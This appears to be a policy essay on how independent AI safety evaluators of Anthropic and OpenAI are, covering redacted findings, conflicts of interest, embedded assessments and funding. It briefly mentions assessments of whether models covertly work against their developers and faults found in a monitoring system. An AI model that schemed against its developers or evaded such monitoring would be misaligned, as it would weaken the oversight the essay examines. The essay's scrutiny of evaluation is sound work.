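In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version gave a central estimate just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered an overall speed-up above two plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". An outsider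 with only the public report could not have made that correction.

Readers can't check METR's own conclusion either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day as the review, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason, that the information could help other developers move faster, is plausible, but a company could use it to justify hiding almost anything about how it does research. METR was free to state its overall conclusions and to publish a table describing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

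Readers had to take METR's word about what it had seen, so its independence matters more here than it would for an experiment anyone can rerun. METR warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

News coverage made the finding sound firmer. According to Brinsa, most of the METR staff involved judged that Anthropic was likely improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast. In its summary of the story, AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year ago, according to "an independent monitoring group". It would have been more useful to say that the group was a nonprofit that Anthropic had allowed in, and that Anthropic had redacted most of the group's evidence.

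### The standard that evaluators wrote for themselves

METR belongs to the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations. The forum has published a standard called AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for calling an evaluation independent and comes with a checklist. An evaluator must be able to state that the developer did not exercise "organizational or financial control" over it, and must have clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation. The standard also includes more specific questions, such as whether any competitor of the developer owns part of the evaluator, and whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor.

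The social scientist Joe Bak-Coleman, who led the studies of industry ties in social media research, thinks the AEF-1 standard has many gaps. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticized the forum's members for their shared staff and donors. People involved in the project replied by pointing him to the standard. A few days later, in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) went through it clause by clause.

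| Situation | What AEF-1 requires |
|---|---|
| An evaluator also works for the developer | The checklist asks about it directly |
| An evaluator left the developer last month | No specific question; only the general duty to disclose potential conflicts |
| An evaluator is discussing a job there | The same |
| A competitor owns shares in the evaluator's organisation | Disclosure of the stake |
| A competitor controls the evaluator's organisation | The ban on control mentions only the developer under evaluation |

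Bak-Coleman is right that the question about employment doesn't cover recent jobs. It contains the word "simultaneously", so someone who resigned from OpenAI on Friday could truthfully answer "no" on Monday. Journals have long avoided this problem by asking about a fixed period, such as 48 months at PNAS. Bak-Coleman gives the example of a researcher who left OpenAI for METR and then worked on the Frontier Risk Report, which assessed OpenAI. The report's AEF-1 checklist doesn't mention the earlier job. Another researcher consulted for OpenAI on how persuasive AI could be and later co-wrote an evaluation of an OpenAI model for Transluce, a nonprofit research lab.

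Former employees may well be harsher on their old company than anyone else, and they know where to look for problems. That is a good reason to let them take part in evaluations, but they should still disclose their connection to the company.

The most troubling case is METR's November assessment of Anthropic. One of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job, yet the question about simultaneous employment was correctly answered "no". METR doesn't seem to have hidden the talks, because Bak-Coleman's link for them leads to the disclosures in METR's own report. METR apparently disclosed them under the general duty to disclose, since the specific question didn't cover them.

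But disclosure was the weaker of two remedies. METR promises to mitigate conflicts of interest where possible and disclose the rest. Its policy, as Bak-Coleman quotes it, sets a sensible test. Staff should write down the full details of any potential conflict and how the person contributed, then ask whether a reasonable outsider who read them would have "materially less trust in the assessment". Most people would trust an assessment less if one of its authors might soon be on the company's payroll, especially when they can't see the evidence. Taking that person off the project looks possible unless they had knowledge nobody else could supply, in which case METR should explain what it was.

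There is no sign that the talks softened the result, which contradicted the impression Anthropic's public report had given. It is also unclear which answer the company would have preferred, because its chief executive had warned in September that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI and had used this to argue for slowing down.

Bak-Coleman is right about what AEF-1 says on competitors, but the problem is less worrying in practice. A company that secretly controlled an evaluator could use it to damage a rival, and AEF-1 should forbid that. In his real example, which is milder, Anthropic invested in 2025 in Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, and Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, and Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't show any control. Two American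 heart associations are stricter about competitors' money. They let a guideline panel member with a tie to a rival product join the discussion but not vote.

He also objects that the forum's standard lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The duty to disclose potential conflicts could naturally be read to cover a major donor who owns a large share of the company under evaluation. But evaluators would have to recognise this as a conflict themselves, and they may not know what their donors own. It would be better to ask evaluators directly whether anyone who gives more than, say, a tenth of their income has a financial interest in the developer or its rivals.

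### Shared donors, shared staff, shared offices

The forum's members have many ties to one another and to the industry. One of METR's board members, formerly its chief operating officer, was a founding adviser to Transluce. The head of Guidelight, which is also a member, once advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, later directed a programme at the donor organisation Longview Philanthropy, and co-founded the Forecasting Research Institute. Bak-Coleman sees a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move among all three. He asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell.

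The comparison is fair as a test of appearances, but it assumes that the donors' money biases evaluators in the companies' favor. METR's supporters include Britain's AI Security Institute, large foundations, pooled funds run by Longview and others, and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. METR's stated mission is to help the world avoid catastrophic mistakes with AI, and it warns that humanity could lose control of AI systems. So METR may feel pressure from developers to be tactful, and may also have reason to expect that donors who share its fears would welcome alarming findings. These pressures don't cancel out, because pressure from developers mostly influences how an evaluator writes about a company, while donors' expectations influence which dangers it studies.

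METR's About page names many donors but gives no amounts, whereas Epoch AI publishes the size of nearly every gift. In a post about its security, METR (2026) says it sorts information, including its funding and its relationships with AI companies, into six levels of confidentiality from public to "internally siloed". Readers most need to see an evaluator's own funding, although any organisation that handles developers' secrets must keep some information confidential.

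Personal ties are harder to regulate. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that the shared research centre where it works also hosts some of those employees. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the newsletter writer Gyges (2026) points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict of interest. Gyges concludes that METR isn't meaningfully independent, that it has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

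The last point is the strongest, and METR could not fix the problem by changing who it associates with. The point about staff is also fair, since METR lists about 25 technical staff and has agreed to work inside Anthropic and OpenAI at the same time. But Gyges goes too far in suggesting that embedding METR looks like an attempt to evade oversight. METR's visits have already exposed faults in a monitoring system and a misleading figure in a risk report, and nobody else was in a position to find either.

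### OpenAI's embedded assessments

An embedded assessment places outside evaluators in the developer's offices, with access to its systems, staff and documents. Nuclear regulators and bank supervisors have worked this way for decades. METR carried out the first embedded assessment in frontier AI, spending three weeks at Anthropic. In the summer, METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. They couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and there was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

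In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". The company named its first four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Assessor | Main task | A notable limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers | It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
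| Goodfire | Analysing models' internals during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The first phase covers only that run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | It can't publish results on internal-only models |

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), many researchers said that this fell far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo's staff have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can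 ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Transluce agrees with the critics about the label. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in detail and states that Transluce's access isn't comparable to an employee's. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI pays for the computing and provides equipment and a workspace. OpenAI must approve each member of the team and can screen them for conflicts of interest, so it has a say in who is too conflicted to assess it.

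In other ways the terms are much better than those of a year earlier. Transluce has editorial control and will publish what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) likewise treats the right to explain its limits in public as essential. Under Apollo's agreement, OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Readers still won't see the withheld evidence under these terms, but they can learn that it was withheld and how much it matters.

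The timing could make it harder for Transluce to stay independent. Its pilot with OpenAI lasts six weeks from early December, and the two plan a fuller assessment with deeper access for early 2027, on terms they haven't yet settled. Transluce will therefore be finishing its first report on OpenAI at about the time it negotiates the terms of the next assessment.

Goodfire has the weakest claim to be an independent assessor. The newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined. It may do excellent work, and OpenAI can use the help, but a reporter shouldn't count it as a fourth outside check on OpenAI's safety.

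### Paying for an evaluator, and keeping the door open

Anthropic pays one of its evaluators directly. In September it chose the consulting firm Accenture to embed staff who will attack its newest models and test its safeguards. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Less than a month later, Anthropic wrote that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is so large that it could survive without Anthropic, but the team doing this work might not.

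Anthropic said that the money should come from a pooled fund or from governments, and that it was paying directly because neither source existed yet. An article at Tech Policy Press proposes such a pool, an AI Assessment Fund that developers would finance together. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, would start it by gathering its founding members and providing the first money. A pool would stop any one company from rewarding a lenient evaluator, but the industry as a whole could still favour lenient ones, so someone other than the contributors would have to choose who gets the money.

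Pooled funding also wouldn't have changed much for METR, which already takes no money from developers. Its difficulty is access, and each of the usual remedies addresses a different part of the problem.

| Remedy | What it would fix | What it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled funding | A developer paying its own evaluator | The developer's power to refuse access |
| Cooling-off periods | Evaluators moving straight to the company they assessed | The organisation's need for another invitation |
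| Government evaluators | Reliance on donors and developers for money | Governments' own interests, and access too unless a law guarantees it |
| Guaranteed access | The fear of being shut out | Who pays, and who decides on redactions |
| Rules from financial auditing | Many personal and financial conflicts | A company choosing and paying its auditor |

A cooling-off period bars people from certain jobs for a time after an assessment. For one year, some senior American bank examiners can't take paid work from a bank they supervised, and senior audit staff face a similar limit on senior financial jobs at a client. A rule like this would have made the job talks at METR pointless, at least in the short run. OpenAI's programme also has cooling-off rules. Charnock and colleagues recommend such periods mainly to protect developers, by keeping evaluators from taking one company's secrets to its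 competitors. A ban meant to protect the public has to cover jobs at the company the evaluator assessed.

A one-year ban on evaluators' staff joining developers they have assessed would harm such a small field. METR has assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, so a strict ban would keep its staff out of most of the leading developers for a year after they left, and some good researchers would never join METR. A ban on negotiating for a job during an assessment would do much less harm and would have covered the November case.

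Government evaluators don't depend on donations or a developer's goodwill for their salaries. Ten members, including Britain, the United States and the European Union, cooperate in a network that began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The network, now called NAAIMES, describes its job as strengthening the science of evaluation (NAAIMES, 2026), which is quite different from inspecting companies. Government bodies also rely on the same small group of experts. Britain's AI Security Institute is one of METR's funders and partners, so agreement between the two is weaker confirmation than it looks.

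Guaranteed access would do the most to free evaluators from needing a developer's goodwill. It would bring *d* in the earlier formula close to zero, because evaluators could no longer lose future access by making a harsh claim. Bank examiners have this protection because the law gives them access that the bank can't revoke. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors when he promised to host them, but these evaluators have no legal right to access.

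The European Union may come closest to making evaluators independent. Its AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, and draft rules from this year would specify that this includes access to the model's weights (its trained parameters), the infrastructure that runs it, and everything the developer's own employees can access. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, welcomed the draft partly because it would limit long legal fights over access. Because the Commission would hold the power to require access, an evaluator working for it could publish an unwelcome finding without worrying that the developer would stop cooperating.

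For voluntary assessments, Charnock and colleagues propose a contract that imitates some of this. Evaluators would get any information they ask for unless the developer gives them a specific reason for refusing. They would publish detailed reports at least every quarter and state whether redactions affected the conclusions. Serious unresolved concerns would go to the board and, as the system matures, to a government body. These are good terms, but Charnock and colleagues also mention reassuring nervous developers with a clause that would let a company withdraw before the findings come out. Such a clause would again let companies exit silently, which would undo much of the benefit of the other terms.

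Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire a third party each year to audit whether they comply with the law. These developers also pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September.

The accord promises auditors, but it does not provide all the safeguards that the word suggests. Financial auditors also take money from the companies they examine, but they check the accounts against detailed rules, and the law limits the jobs they can take afterwards. OpenAI has presented its four embedded assessments as part of meeting its commitments under the accord, so some of the promised auditors may be the organisations that did those assessments, working on the same terms.
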